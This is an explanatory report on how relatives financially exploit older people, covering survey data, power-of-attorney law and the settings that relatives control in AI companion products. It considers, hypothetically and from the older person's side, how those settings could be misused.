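# Elder financial exploitation by relatives and what an AI assistant owes the older person it serves

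## What elder financial exploitation is and how often relatives commit it

Elder financial exploitation means taking or using what an older person owns, such as her savings or her house, in a way that is unlawful or improper. Researchers class it as a form of elder abuse, alongside physical, sexual and emotional abuse and neglect. The exploiter is sometimes a stranger who offers a false investment or invents an emergency, but is often someone the victim knows and depends on, such as a son who does the banking or a paid aide who does the shopping.

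A relative who manages an older person's money may also set up an AI assistant for her. In this report, the "configurer" is the relative, who controls the assistant's settings, and the "dependent user" is the older person who talks to it. If the configurer is stealing from the dependent user, what the assistant should do depends partly on how such theft works and how common it is. Most of the evidence is American, and so are the legal terms.

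### The main forms

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, sorts cases by whether the victim knows the perpetrator. It uses "elder scams" for cases involving strangers and "elder theft" for those involving people the victim knows, according to NASCUS's *Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* (2024), a summary from the association of state credit union supervisors. Strangers have to persuade the victim to send money, and they like fast payment methods that can't be reversed; AARP (2023), the US membership organisation for older people, mentions gift cards and wire transfers. A relative mostly doesn't need to persuade the victim, because he already has the card, the password or the right to sign.

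In the simplest form of exploitation, a relative takes the older person's cash or jewellery, or keeps money withdrawn with a bank card whose PIN she shared so that someone could buy her groceries.

Exploitation is harder to identify when the account is joint. A widow might add her son to her account so that he can pay the electricity bill. She still thinks of the money as hers, but the bank now treats him as a second owner. *Elder Financial Exploitation* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Resource Center on LGBTQ+ Aging, warns that adding family members to an account may legally allow them to use the money. If the son then pays his own rent from the account, the payment looks like any other. Whether he has done wrong depends on what he and his mother intended, which usually nobody wrote down.

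A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to act for them, for example by paying bills, selling shares or running a bank account. The holder, called an "agent" in American statutes, owes the older person a fiduciary duty, which means he must act loyally and carefully for her. He misuses the authority when he uses it to benefit himself. Bank tellers find this hard to spot because the document is valid and the holder is allowed to write cheques. *Recognizing Elder Financial Exploitation & What to Do About It* (2026), a guide from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, puts the misuse of trusts and guardianships under the same heading.

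With pressured gifts and loans, the older person hands over the money herself. Adults may give their children what they like, even unwisely, so whether the transfer is exploitation depends on whether she really consented. One reason her consent might not be real is that she lacks decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and make a particular decision. Capacity depends on the decision, so a woman with early dementia may be able to decide on a birthday cheque but not on a second mortgage. The definition that Forvis Mazars reproduces covers anyone who takes an elderly person's property when they know, or clearly should know, that the owner lacks the capacity to agree.

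Consent may also be invalid because of undue influence, which is pressure, dependence or deceit that overcomes a person's free choice. This can happen even to someone with full capacity. The pressure can be subtle. For example, a daughter may put enough pressure on her parent by wondering aloud who will do the cooking if she has to move away for work.

Exploiters use the same methods to obtain transfers of property, where more is at stake. An older person may sign over the deed to her house, perhaps in return for a promise of lifelong care, and lose at once what a thief with a bank card would need months to take. She may also change her will or grant a new power of attorney.

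In the United States, suspicions about any of these go to adult protective services, the state or local agencies that investigate reports of abuse of vulnerable adults. Sources of data on exploitation include these agencies' files, surveys, helpline logs, bank filings and consumer complaints. Their estimates of how much of it relatives commit differ widely.

### What older people report in surveys

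*Under the Radar* (2011), by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging, reports the most detailed American survey, conducted in New York State in 2009. Interviewers called random telephone numbers and collected answers about 4,156 people aged 60 and over who lived outside nursing homes and similar facilities. Proxies answered for 156 of them. The survey was designed to cover exploitation by relatives, friends, neighbours and paid helpers, but not by strangers.

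The researchers asked about five things. Three counted as exploitation even if they happened only once: taking money or property without permission, forcing or misleading someone into giving up property or signing a legal document, and impersonating someone to obtain goods or money. The other two concerned people who stopped paying their share of household costs. These counted only if they happened more than ten times a year and the respondent called them very serious.

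The 2011 report found that 4.2% of respondents had been exploited in the previous year. *Financial Exploitation of Older Adults* (Peterson, Burnes and colleagues, 2014) studied the same 4,156 people and found 2.7% for the previous year and 4.7% over their later lives. The lower past-year figure is safer to use. The two past-year figures probably differ because the 2011 team counted some serious events as past-year even when the respondent could not say when they had happened. The 2011 totals seem to reflect this. In that report, 173 people reported major exploitation at some time since turning 60, and 171 reported it for the past year alone, which would mean that almost nobody had suffered it earlier and then seen it stop.

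The 2014 figure changes an often-repeated ratio. Agencies in New York knew of 0.96 victims of financial exploitation per 1,000 older residents, while the 2011 survey found 42.1. *The New York State Cost of Financial Exploitation Study* (2016), from the national association of adult protective services (NAPSA), therefore says that "only 1 in 44" cases was reported. With the 2014 figure, the ratio is about 1 in 28. Some agencies also could not produce their numbers, so the true gap is probably narrower still, though very large.

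*Elder abuse in Australia* (2022), from the Australian Institute of Family Studies (AIFS), reports on a larger survey, based on 2020 interviews with a nationally representative sample of 7,000 people aged 65 and over, again living in the community. Two per cent had experienced financial abuse in the previous twelve months, and nearly a third of those had experienced more than one kind.

Both surveys asked who committed the abuse. The New York column below covers the 177 perpetrators of major exploitation whom victims named, and the Australian column covers all perpetrators of financial abuse. The published Australian shares add up to only 89%.

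| Relationship to the older person | New York | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Son or daughter | 18% | 33% |
| Grandchild | 12% | 5% |
| Spouse or partner | 7% | 5% |
| Son- or daughter-in-law | 3% | 3% |
| Other relatives, including step-children | 14% | 19% |
| All relatives | 54% | 65% |
| Friend | 14% | 9% |
| Paid carer or service provider | 16% | 7% |

Relatives are the majority of perpetrators in both countries, and sons and daughters are the largest single group. *Older adults are at risk of financial abuse* (Medical Xpress, 2014), which carried the publisher's press summary of the 2014 paper, gives a slightly higher family share of 57.9% for New York, but the difference is small enough to ignore.

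Studies agree less on the share of exploitation attributed to paid carers, which ranges from almost nothing in Australia to 31% in the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Perpetrator Identity and Poly-victimization*, a research summary that puts family members at 54%. Some of the variation must come from how many older people in each sample employed a carer.

The results also depend on how the questions are worded. In New York, 144 people said someone had stolen from them or used their things without permission, and only 27 said someone had forced or misled them into giving something away. The Australian interviewers asked about pressure to give or lend money, possessions or property. This was the most common form, reported by 42% of victims, ahead of taking without permission at 34%. Ten per cent reported pressure to make or change a will. An older woman who gave in to a nagging son would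 probably say yes to the Australian question, but she might well say no to the New York question about being forced or misled, because he did neither.

Some published rates are much higher. A fact sheet from the National Resource Center on LGBTQ+ Aging puts the rate at one in five older adults but gives no time period or source. *Financial Stressors and Resources Associated With Financial Exploitation* (Hall, Moray and colleagues, 2022) cites a range of 5% to 11% from population surveys. A poll of 1,169 American adults that AARP commissioned in July 2023 found that 21% knew someone aged 50 or over who had been exploited by someone the victim knew. This does not measure prevalence, because each respondent knows many older people and several respondents may know the same victim.

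### What callers tell a helpline

The National Center on Elder Abuse, a US resource centre, answers questions from the public by telephone, email and social media. For *Elder Abuse Characteristics*, Weissberger, Goodman and colleagues coded 1,939 of these contacts, made between August 2014 and June 2017. Abuse came up in 818 of them, and financial abuse was the most common complaint, with 449 contacts. Relatives were 46.8% of the perpetrators the coders could identify, according to Physician's Weekly.

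That percentage covers every kind of abuse, so it is not the family's share of financial abuse. The Association of Health Care Journalists gives the study's figure for financial abuse by the family as 61.8%. This is the share of calls about relatives that involved money, not the share of financial cases in which relatives were responsible.

*Elder abuse in the COVID-19 era* (Weissberger, Lim and colleagues, 2022), a later study by the same group, compared calls from the year beginning March 2018 with calls from the first year of the pandemic. Money was the subject of 46% of the 795 calls alleging abuse in the earlier year and 41% of the 550 in the pandemic year. Relatives were the alleged perpetrators in 34% and 37% of all abuse calls. These shares are lower than in the group's earlier study mostly because they include calls that did not identify the perpetrator's relationship, about a fifth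 of the total. Without those calls, the shares are roughly 44% and 47%. For financial abuse alone, relatives were again the largest group in both years. Strangers were the alleged perpetrators in 7.5% and 5.5% of all abuse calls.

Callers to an elder abuse helpline select themselves, so their calls can't show how often strangers rob older people. Someone who has lost money to a fake broker will call the bank or the police, while the helpline attracts people with suspicions about family, such as a woman who thinks her brother is emptying their mother's account. Only 23% of callers in the first year and 28% in the second were calling on their own behalf, so much of this evidence is one person's suspicion about another, often heard once and from one side. The coders had to decide from short notes whether a call alleged abuse, and they agreed on about 85% of their first judgements.

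### Sums of money, and why official totals point to strangers

AARP, working with NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, estimated that Americans over 60 lose $28.3 billion a year to financial exploitation. People the victim knows take $20.3 billion of that, or 72%, and strangers take $8 billion. Earlier estimates were $2.9 billion, $36.5 billion and $273.5 billion. AARP's method combines three data sets, removes likely duplicates, and then corrects for unreported cases, using a different correction for each type of perpetrator.

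That last step, the correction for unreported cases, has the largest effect on the result. AARP assumes that 87.5% of victims never report a perpetrator they know, while only a third fail to report a stranger, so it multiplies known-person losses by eight and stranger losses by one and a half. Dividing AARP's estimates by these factors gives reported losses of about $2.5 billion to people the victim knows and about $5.3 billion to strangers, which is consistent with AARP's total of $7.8 billion. The correction therefore reduces strangers' share of the losses from about two thirds to little more than a quarter.

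The one-in-eight reporting rate comes from a single 2020 study, as Woolley noted in a report for wealthmanagement.com. If the true rate were one in four, losses to people the victim knows would drop to about $10 billion, or 56% of the total. Those people would still take more than strangers, as AARP concluded, but by a smaller margin than the headline suggests. They also include friends and paid carers, and AARP's split does not show how much relatives take. Woolley reports that the average loss is $50,000 when the victim knows the person and $17,000 when the person is a stranger, figures that do not depend on the correction for underreporting.

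Many older people exploited by relatives probably don't report it. In the Australian survey, which asked victims directly, three in ten had sought help or advice. A quarter of those, or fewer than one in twelve of all victims, had gone to the police. The most common response was to speak to the person responsible.

Official totals are based on the losses people report. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of about $3 billion in fraud losses from people aged 60 and over, five times the 2020 level, according to Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*. The 2024 figure was $2.4 billion, but the FTC estimated the true cost that year at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. The range is wide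 largely because so little is known about unreported fraud.

The FBI's figure for 2025 is larger, at $7.7 billion in fraud losses for the same age group (Greenberg, 2026, *How advisors build guardrails against elder financial exploitation*). Forvis Mazars, citing the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, gives a matching share of 37% of $20.877 billion. Both agencies collect complaints about scams such as investment fraud, romance scams and impostors. A mother whose son has drained her savings has little reason to file an internet crime complaint, so losses like hers are mostly missing from both totals.

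Bank filings fall in between. FinCEN looked at 155,415 reports mentioning elder financial exploitation that banks and other firms filed between June 2022 and June 2023, covering about $27 billion in suspicious activity. About 20% of them involved trusted people stealing from the victim, and FinCEN found that adult children were the most frequent perpetrators of such theft. Filings have since become more frequent. They averaged 15,993 a month from mid-2023 into early 2024, up from roughly 13,000 a month before, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues analysis on elder financial exploitation*. By the first quarter of 2026, 7.9% of all suspicious activity reports referred to elder exploitation, according to Forvis Mazars. The 20% figure for theft by trusted people is likely to be too low, because banks report transactions that look odd to them, such as a wire transfer to an unknown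 company abroad, and a son's weekly withdrawals from a joint account do not look odd.

Even the clients of victim services are a selected group. In *Trust and Betrayal Trauma in Older Adult Financial Exploitation*, Hall, Lichtenberg and Gomez (2023) studied 95 clients of a Wayne State University programme that helps older people deal with the financial effects of exploitation. Trusted people had exploited 32 of them, about a third.

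The surveys are the best guide to who exploits older people within relationships of trust, because they reach victims who never reported anything. They cannot show how much exploitation is committed by relatives rather than strangers, at least in New York, where the survey's designers tried to exclude exploitation by strangers. AARP's estimate is the most serious attempt to compare the two, but it depends on an uncertain multiplier.

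### How many family caregivers steal

Most family caregivers do not steal from the person they look after. None of these studies sampled caregivers and measured how many steal, so this claim is inferred from how many older people are exploited. If 2.7% of older New Yorkers are exploited in a year and relatives commit a little over half of that exploitation, then about 1.5% lose money to a relative that year. The Australian figures give about 1.3%. Even if the surveys missed nine cases in ten, around 85% of older people would go through the year without a relative taking anything from them.

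This is consistent with relatives making up a large share of perpetrators. Relatives do much of the shopping, banking and bill-paying for older people, and with that much access they will account for many of the offenders even if very few of them offend. Enzler, Reyes-Ortiz and Burnett (2019), in *Perpetrator Demographics Associated With Adult Protective Services—Confirmed Financial Exploitation Cases*, analysed more than 16,000 reports of financial exploitation in one state. The odds that investigators would confirm a case were 1.75 times as high when the alleged perpetrator was a son, 1.61 times as high for a daughter and 2.72 times as high for a grandchild. These figures cover only people who had already been accused, so they give no reason to suspect a grandchild whom nobody has accused.

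Some older people face a higher risk than average, and they are the people most likely to have a relative managing things for them. Peterson and colleagues found that respondents who needed help with at least one everyday task, such as shopping or preparing meals, were 1.69 times as likely to report exploitation in the past year. Respondents in poverty were 1.72 times as likely to report it, and the risk was 16% higher for each additional household member other than a spouse. Black respondents had 3.8 times the risk of others, though the margin of error ran from 1.1 to 13.

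The largest gap in the evidence concerns people with cognitive impairment. The New York survey excluded them, as did its ten-year follow-up, described in *Estimated Incidence and Factors Associated With Risk of Elder Mistreatment* (Burnes, Hancock and colleagues, 2021). This was hard to avoid in a telephone survey. But people with dementia are more likely to need a relative to manage their accounts and less likely to notice or remember missing money, so the 1.5% figure could be far too low for them. The Association of Health Care Journalists cites a National Council on Aging figure that nearly half of people with dementia have experienced abuse or neglect, but this includes everything from missed meals to violence and does not separate out financial exploitation.

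There is also no known rate of exploitation by relatives with formal authority. Bolkan, Teaster and colleagues (2019), in *PRELIMINARY FINDINGS ON FAMILY PERPETRATORS AS DESIGNATED SURROGATE DECISION MAKERS*, wrote that no reliable documentation existed of how much exploitation such people commit. They gathered 450 cases from six US counties in which adult protective services had substantiated abuse by holders of powers of attorney, guardians or representative payees, who receive someone's government benefits on their behalf. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many people in those counties held such a role and did the job honestly. Powers of attorney are private documents, and many never come to any agency's notice.

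## Why a relative who manages the money has a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when he has a duty to act for someone else but would gain by acting differently. Having a conflict does not mean he has done anything wrong. A son who pays his mother's bills and expects to inherit her house has a conflict from the first bill he pays. He still has it even if he does his duty by spending $30,000 of her savings on a good home aide.

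Nearly every relative who manages a parent's money has this conflict of interest, and most of them do not steal, so the conflict is poor evidence against any particular relative. But it is a good reason for someone else to be able to see what the relative does, especially if the relative also controls the settings of the parent's AI assistant.

### Where the conflict comes from

The most obvious source of the conflict is inheritance. Suppose a mother needs an aide for 20 hours a week at $30 an hour, which costs $31,200 a year. If her two children will split her estate equally, each inherits $15,600 less for every year the aide comes. The daughter who decides how many hours to buy is partly spending money she expects to inherit. She would gain financially by concluding that her mother manages fine without help in the mornings, though that conclusion may also be correct.

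Some relatives act on this motive. Jackson and Hafemeister (2010), in *Financial Abuse of Elderly People vs. Other Forms of Elder Abuse*, studied 71 cases of abuse that adult protective services in Virginia had confirmed, 54 of which involved money. In three instances, someone denied the older person services or medical care to save money. In two others, someone asked for an inheritance early or took it.

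A relative may also need the parent's house or income now. If a father moves to a nursing home, the family may have to sell his house to pay the fees, and a son who lives there would lose his home. That makes the son a poor judge of whether his father can still cope with the stairs. A daughter who lives partly on her father's pension has a similar reason to resist any change in how he spends it.

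A daughter who has cooked, driven and cleaned for a parent for ten years without pay may feel that the family owes her something, particularly if a brother who rarely visits will inherit half. The parent often agrees. Hafemeister (2003), in *Financial Abuse of the Elderly in Domestic Settings*, points out that both the older person and the relative may believe the relative has some right to the money, which makes it hard to tell a willing transfer from an abusive one.

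In one of the Virginia cases, a woman had helped her husband's grandmother for 17 years with pills, shopping and bills, and the whole family had agreed to put her name on the grandmother's bank account. When she separated from her husband, she began using the account to pay her own rent and phone bill. The grandmother, who was 87, was not upset. She thought the woman had earned a share of the money by helping her. The grandson tried to press charges, but the police refused because his wife's name was on the account. Adult protective services had nevertheless confirmed the case as exploitation.

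Help can also turn into theft gradually. Hafemeister describes how a relative may start with useful advice about investments, take over more as the older person's mind declines, and end up taking money for himself. Nobody may be able to say exactly when the help became theft. Families and cultures differ in how much they expect older people to share with relatives in need, so a nephew may sincerely believe that he is doing something normal when a caseworker would call it abuse.

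### Dependence in the Virginia cases

Jackson and Hafemeister interviewed the caseworkers and, separately, the older people or someone who knew them well. Relatives were the perpetrators in 48 of the 71 cases. Across all the cases, including those that involved only physical abuse or neglect, 42% of perpetrators depended on the victim financially, 37% for a place to live, and 29% emotionally.

The cases only partly support the idea that the relative to worry about is an unemployed son living with his parent, because financial dependence was concentrated in the 16 "hybrid" cases, in which the older person suffered physical abuse or neglect as well as exploitation. All 16 perpetrators were relatives. In 63% of these cases the victim and perpetrator lived together, and the abuse lasted about ten years on average.

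The 38 cases that involved only money were different. Relatives were responsible for 20 of them, victim and perpetrator lived together in 24%, and the exploitation lasted less than three years on average. The perpetrators typically had their own income. In ten of these cases, the researchers found that the perpetrator had betrayed a trust that had seemed well founded. None of those ten depended on the victim for money, and they appear to have given in to an opportunity. So a relative isn't a safe choice just because he has a good salary and his own house.

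The study has no comparison group of honest caregivers, so it can't show how much dependence raises the risk. Many honest caregivers also live with a parent or rely on a parent's income. The researchers did not interview the perpetrators, to avoid endangering the victims, so their information about dependence comes from other people.

### How the law manages the conflict

If the law forbade anyone with a conflict of interest to hold a power of attorney, it would exclude most of the people an older person would want to appoint, because they are her heirs. The older common-law rule came close to such a ban by requiring the holder to act solely for the benefit of the person who appointed him. According to Whitton (2013), in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, a holder who had a conflict or received a benefit without that person's consent could be liable even if he had caused no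 loss. This rule suits a business that can give or refuse consent, but a person with advanced dementia cannot do either.

NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) instead regulates what holders of a power of attorney do. Its official comment acknowledges that most holders are relatives with "inherent conflicts of interest". NCCUSL, now usually called the Uniform Law Commission, is a body of state-appointed lawyers who draft model laws for states to adopt. Whitton, the drafting committee's reporter, counted 14 adopting jurisdictions in early 2013. Oklahoma followed with its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act 2021* (2021) and Michigan in 2023, and more than half of the states now have some version. The section numbers below are those of the model Act, which many states renumber.

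Section 114 sets out the holder's duties. The document cannot remove the most basic ones, which are to follow the older person's reasonable expectations as far as he knows them, otherwise act in her best interest, be honest, and stay within the powers she gave him. Unless the document provides otherwise, he must also act loyally for her benefit, take the care that people in his position ordinarily take, and keep a record of all the money he receives and spends for her. He may not create a conflict that would keep him from judging her interests impartially. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023), the document cannot waive the duty to keep records.

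Section 114(d) covers a conflict of interest that the relative already has. If he holds the older person's power of attorney and acts with care, competence and diligence in her best interest, he is not liable merely because he also benefits or has his own interest in her property. Whitton gives the example of a father and son who own a rental property together, where the son holds the father's power of attorney. If the son sells at a good price to pay his father's medical bills, he has done nothing wrong, even though he keeps his own share. If he sells cheaply because he is in debt and needs cash fast, he has breached his duty. A low price alone does not prove a breach, since a cheap sale to pay the father's urgent medical bills would probably be acceptable.

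States can set a stricter rule. The Maine Legislature's *§5-914. Agent's duties* protects the holder of a power of attorney only if he acts for the "sole interest" of the person who appointed him. It is unclear how much difference this makes in practice, since the holder may still benefit as well.

Under section 201(a), the holder of a power of attorney can make gifts, change who receives an account or insurance policy at death, or create or alter a trust only if the document expressly authorises that act. A clause letting the holder do everything the older person could do does not grant these powers. If the document authorises gifts only in general terms, section 217 limits gifts to each recipient to the annual amount that federal law exempts from gift tax, so larger gifts need specific authorisation.

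Section 116 lets many people ask a court to review the holder's conduct. They include the older person's spouse, children, grandchildren and likely heirs, her caregiver, a protective agency, and anyone else who can show sufficient interest in her welfare. Under section 117, a holder who has broken the rules must restore her property to the value it would have had if he had followed them. Some documents contain a clause that frees the holder from liability, but under section 115 the clause does not cover dishonesty, and it has no effect if he got it inserted by abusing her trust.

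### Telling a permitted benefit from exploitation

These rules bind people who hold a power of attorney. A relative without one can still commit theft or fraud or use undue influence. Much the same questions apply in both cases, namely what the older person wanted and what she got in return. If the relative holds a power of attorney, it also matters whether it authorized what he did.

Suppose a daughter buys her father's groceries with her own card and pays herself back from his account. Section 112 entitles her to reimbursement of reasonable expenses, but if she knowingly charges him for her own family's food as well, it becomes exploitation. Either could appear on a bank statement as a transfer of $180 every Friday, and only the receipts can show which it is. The transfer is also fine if father and daughter eat together and he has agreed to a round weekly sum. Missing receipts suggest poor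 bookkeeping more than theft.

Suppose a son lives rent-free in his mother's house in exchange for looking after her. The room would rent for $900 a month, and he provides 20 hours of care a week, which would cost her about $2,600 a month from an aide charging $30 an hour. She is better off, and section 114(d) allows him to benefit too. If he stops providing the care and stays in the room, she is supporting him. She is free to do that and may be content to, but someone should ask her whether she is while he is out of the house. Jackson and Hafemeister recorded 18 instances of people living off the victim or misusing her home or other assets. They classed these as improper conduct but thought some of it might not be illegal. The arrangement should also be reviewed once she might be better off in a care home, because the son's housing then depends on her staying in the house.

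A relative can have a conflict of interest even when he continues the older person's own habit of giving. Suppose a grandmother has given each grandchild $500 every Christmas for 15 years. She now has dementia, and her son writes the cheques under a power of attorney, some of them to his own children. He has a duty to do what she would expect, and he is doing it. But, as Whitton notes of such gifts, he can't argue that they serve her best interest, so this duty conflicts with his duty of loyalty. If the document doesn't mention gifts, he has no authority to make them. Whitton recommends that the lawyer address such gifts when drafting the document. If the lawyer forgot, the son has overstepped his powers, but it would be harsh to call him an exploiter.

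Courts have long sympathised with such payments. Whitton cites an 1816 English case in which the court increased the allowance paid to an incapacitated person's niece, reasoning that someone in that person's position would not want the embarrassment of a poor niece. The Christmas cheques would seem much harder to justify if they rose to $10,000, went only to the son's own children, or left the grandmother unable to pay for her care.

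The hardest example is a mother who signs her house over to her daughter three months after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The diagnosis does not settle whether she had the capacity to decide this, and she may have promised the house years ago. But she is giving away her largest asset, all at once, to the person she depends on. Hafemeister warns that even experienced professionals struggle to tell an unwise but legitimate transaction from one that results from undue influence. Evidence from before the diagnosis that she meant to do this would help, as would a secure right for her to go on living there and a lawyer who acts only for her and has heard her explain the plan in private.

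An older person who makes a property deal with a relative needs their own lawyer. One woman in the Virginia study sold her land to her nephew so she could afford to stop work and stay with her dying husband. The nephew promised that she could live there for life, and a lawyer drew up the papers. She was illiterate and believed that her right covered the whole property. Years later she learned that it covered only the ground under her trailer and a parking space. She regretted not having brought her own lawyer.

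If the daughter signs the deed under a power of attorney, she is giving her mother's house to herself. She needs express authority to do this. Unless the power of attorney says otherwise, she must also try to preserve any estate plan she knows her mother has made, if it still serves her mother's interest. Without good evidence that her mother wanted the transfer, this is very likely exploitation.

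### Why misuse often goes unseen

The older person has the best right to check the accounts but is often unable to. In 22 of the 38 Virginia cases that involved only money, the victim did not know what was happening, and in six more the victim knew but did not regard it as abuse. One 80-year-old woman had asked her favourite nephew to look after the proceeds of a property. Over ten years she occasionally asked him about the account, and he always answered "All is well." She checked only when he stopped calling, and found that he had spent all $40,000.

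The nephew's case was one of 12 in which the perpetrator held a power of attorney, and the researchers concluded that it had been misused in nine of them. The study included only confirmed abuse, so these figures don't show how often people who hold a power of attorney misuse it. Virginia had only recently adopted the Uniform Act when the researchers reported in 2010, so the cases can't show whether the Act helps.

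The right to go to court may help less than the long list in section 116 suggests. The holder of a power of attorney does not have to submit regular accounts to anyone. Under section 114(h), he must produce them only if a court orders it or if the older person, her guardian or another fiduciary, or a protective agency asks. A worried sister is not among those who can ask. NCCUSL kept that group small to protect the older person's financial privacy, and relied on the wider right to go to court as a safeguard. But the sister then has to sue her brother on suspicion, without having seen a bank statement. If their mother still has the capacity to revoke the power of attorney, she can have the case dismissed, and she may well do so if she is afraid of losing her son's help.

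Appointing two holders of a power of attorney is a weaker check than it sounds because, unless the document says otherwise, each can act alone and neither has to monitor the other. However, a holder who actually knows of a breach by the other must tell the older person and, if she is incapacitated, must also act to protect her.

The conflict can get worse when the older person dies if the relative who managed the money is also the executor, the person who settles the estate. Terzo (2026), in *Dad Gives One Daughter Power of Attorney Over His $1.8 Million*, imagines a widowed father who gives one daughter both roles. For years nobody else looks at the withdrawals. When he dies, her siblings find much of the money gone, and she tells them that it paid for his care. The estate has the right to recover the money, but the daughter controls its claims as executor, so she would have to sue herself.

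Under the Uniform Act, the siblings could ask a court to review what she did, and they could ask the probate court to replace her as executor. But the money would already be gone, their father could no longer say what he had agreed to, and Terzo warns that court remedies take years. In the Virginia study, 86% of victims who had lost money or property recovered none of it. Terzo's suggestions for the father's lifetime are easier to carry out. The father could choose different people as holder and executor, require records, and give another relative view-only access to the accounts. View-only access is probably the most useful of these, because a sibling who notices an odd withdrawal can ask the father about it while he can still answer.

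## What a relative controls when setting up an AI assistant

Companies that sell AI assistants for older people often advertise to their children. JubileeTV's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for example, offers relatives "Control that puts YOU in the driver's seat". A relative who signs up usually gets a phone app. Products vary a good deal in how much he can see and change through it.

### Who opens, pays for and ends the service

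ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot with a screen, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations, suggests exercises and reminds people to take their medicine. *Forget Gen Z*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), gives the price as $40 a month or more after a $250 joining fee, though some older people get the robot free through public programmes.

Under Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023), an older person can buy a subscription to the ElliQ robot herself, or someone else can buy it and name her as the user. Either way, she must accept the terms and declare that she has the legal authority to make the agreement on her own behalf. She can cancel renewal through the robot or the website, but somebody then has to return the robot or pay $1,500. According to ElliQ's website, the robot is unsuitable for people with severe cognitive impairment, so most users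 should be able to make these choices.

JubileeTV is a box with a camera and microphone that plugs into the older person's television. Relatives use an app to change her channels, call her and check on her. JubileeTV is more a monitoring system than a companion. Its AI captions video calls and detects activity, such as whether she has got up or a caregiver has visited, according to Axios' *Startup taps AI to improve TV for seniors*.

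JubileeTV's *User Roles & Permissions* divides the app's users into three groups. The "primary admin" owns the subscription and can use every feature, and nobody can reduce their permissions. "Contact admins" can do everything except manage the subscription. Ordinary contacts can do what the admins allow. The page's table of what each group may do has no column for the person who watches the television.

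Only the primary admin can cancel the service or transfer the role to someone else, according to JubileeTV's *Changing the Primary Admin*. If the admin cancels, the box resets, and someone has to disconnect it before the television will work again. An older woman who wants to stop using the service can unplug the box, if she knows how, but she cannot close the account.

The older person may once have had more power. JubileeTV's *App User Guide* (2023) explained, under the heading "TV User has Ultimate Control", how she could change each contact's permissions with her remote control. The current page on roles does not mention this.

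JubileeTV also leaves it to the relative to tell the older person about the monitoring. The company's *Monitor your parents' well-being from your phone* advises him to explain it to her, but the set-up steps it lists do not include getting her agreement. It assures him that it is "common and okay" if she has dementia and forgets about the monitoring.

The third product, Joy, comes from the Californian company ONSCREEN. One version appears on a television, and the other, Joy Calls, phones the older person on any mobile or landline. ONSCREEN first offered Joy Calls free in its home region (*SoCal Seniors Get New 'Joy Calls' Service Free*, 2025) and soon afterwards launched it across the United States. GamesBeat's *Joy Calls launches nationwide as AI phone companion for seniors* describes a free plan with one three-minute call a day and a $29.99 monthly plan with up to five longer calls. The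 older person can sign up herself or a relative can do it for her, but GamesBeat does not explain how she agrees to the calls in the second case.

Smaller companies handle the older person's consent in different ways. The *Terms of Service* (2025) of Eldering, another AI phone service, require a relative to confirm that he has her consent or "the appropriate legal authority". ElderDial's *Terms of Service* require the older person to make the first call from her own phone. The company may then ask her to agree to regular calls, and she can change the schedule during any of them. This is better evidence of consent than a relative's assurance, though he could still be beside her, telling her what to say.

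### What each setting is for and how a relative could misuse it

The makers' help pages explain what the settings do. The claim that a relative could use those settings to exploit someone is an inference from how they work. The pages report no such case, but a company's help pages are an unlikely place to find one. *Navigating Privacy and Trust* (Larubbio, Grba and Freed, 2025), a review of research on older adults and AI assistants, does not describe one either. *Can AI Help Older Adults Age Well?*, the National Council on Aging's advice for families, lists three risks: unhealthy dependency, replacing human contact, and greater vulnerability to scams and bad advice when the mind declines. The list does not include misuse by the relative who sets up the assistant.

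**Facts about the user.** ONSCREEN's *Companion Tab* explains how a caregiver can enter the older person's interests and a "Family Context" for Joy. A daughter might enter her late father's name so that Joy doesn't ask her mother how he is. But a son who is taking money could write that his mother gets confused about her savings and accuses people of stealing. If his mother then told Joy that $2,000 was missing, Joy might comfort her and change the subject. An honest daughter might write the same sentence, because some people with dementia falsely accuse others of theft. ONSCREEN does not explain how much weight Joy gives the caregiver's entries.

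**Permitted topics.** The same screen lets the caregiver exclude "specific topics or political figures". This could spare a father a daily argument about an election, or keep Joy from bringing up a child who died. The caregiver might also be able to exclude banks, wills or the name of a sister who has been asking questions. ONSCREEN doesn't mention any subject that the caregiver cannot exclude. An older woman who asked what a power of attorney allows her son to do might get no useful answer, and she would have no way of knowing why.

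**Reminders and tasks.** ONSCREEN's *"Joy" the AI Companion* describes how caregivers can have Joy ask about medicine and meals and report the answers. JubileeTV's *Smart features at your fingertips* says the product can turn on the television and sound a chime to announce a reminder. The Robot Report notes that caregivers can also set goals that ElliQ encourages the older person to meet. These features are useful when someone keeps forgetting her blood-pressure tablets.

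A relative who can write the reminders an assistant shows his mother could use them to pressure her. "The lawyer is coming at three" is an ordinary reminder, but "You promised Anna the house", on the screen every morning for a month, is closer to undue influence, particularly if her memory is poor and she never made the promise.

**Alerts and summaries.** Joy Calls sends the family a short update after every call, as does its rival AloneAssist (2026). AloneAssist phones the parent each morning for $14.99 a month and alerts the family if she doesn't answer. The television version of Joy also lets the caregiver read the conversations. JubileeTV shows the family when the parent turns on the television, when she moves about and whether anyone is with her. In a testimonial on JubileeTV's site, a son says he noticed that his 87-year-old father had hardly moved for two days, drove over, and found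 him confused from a urinary infection.

Alerts and summaries are probably the most dangerous settings for someone whose relative is stealing from her, because he can learn what she says without changing anything. Suppose she tells Joy that she thinks her son is taking her money. If he is the caregiver on the account, he can read it that evening. She may have confided in Joy because she was afraid to tell anyone he knows.

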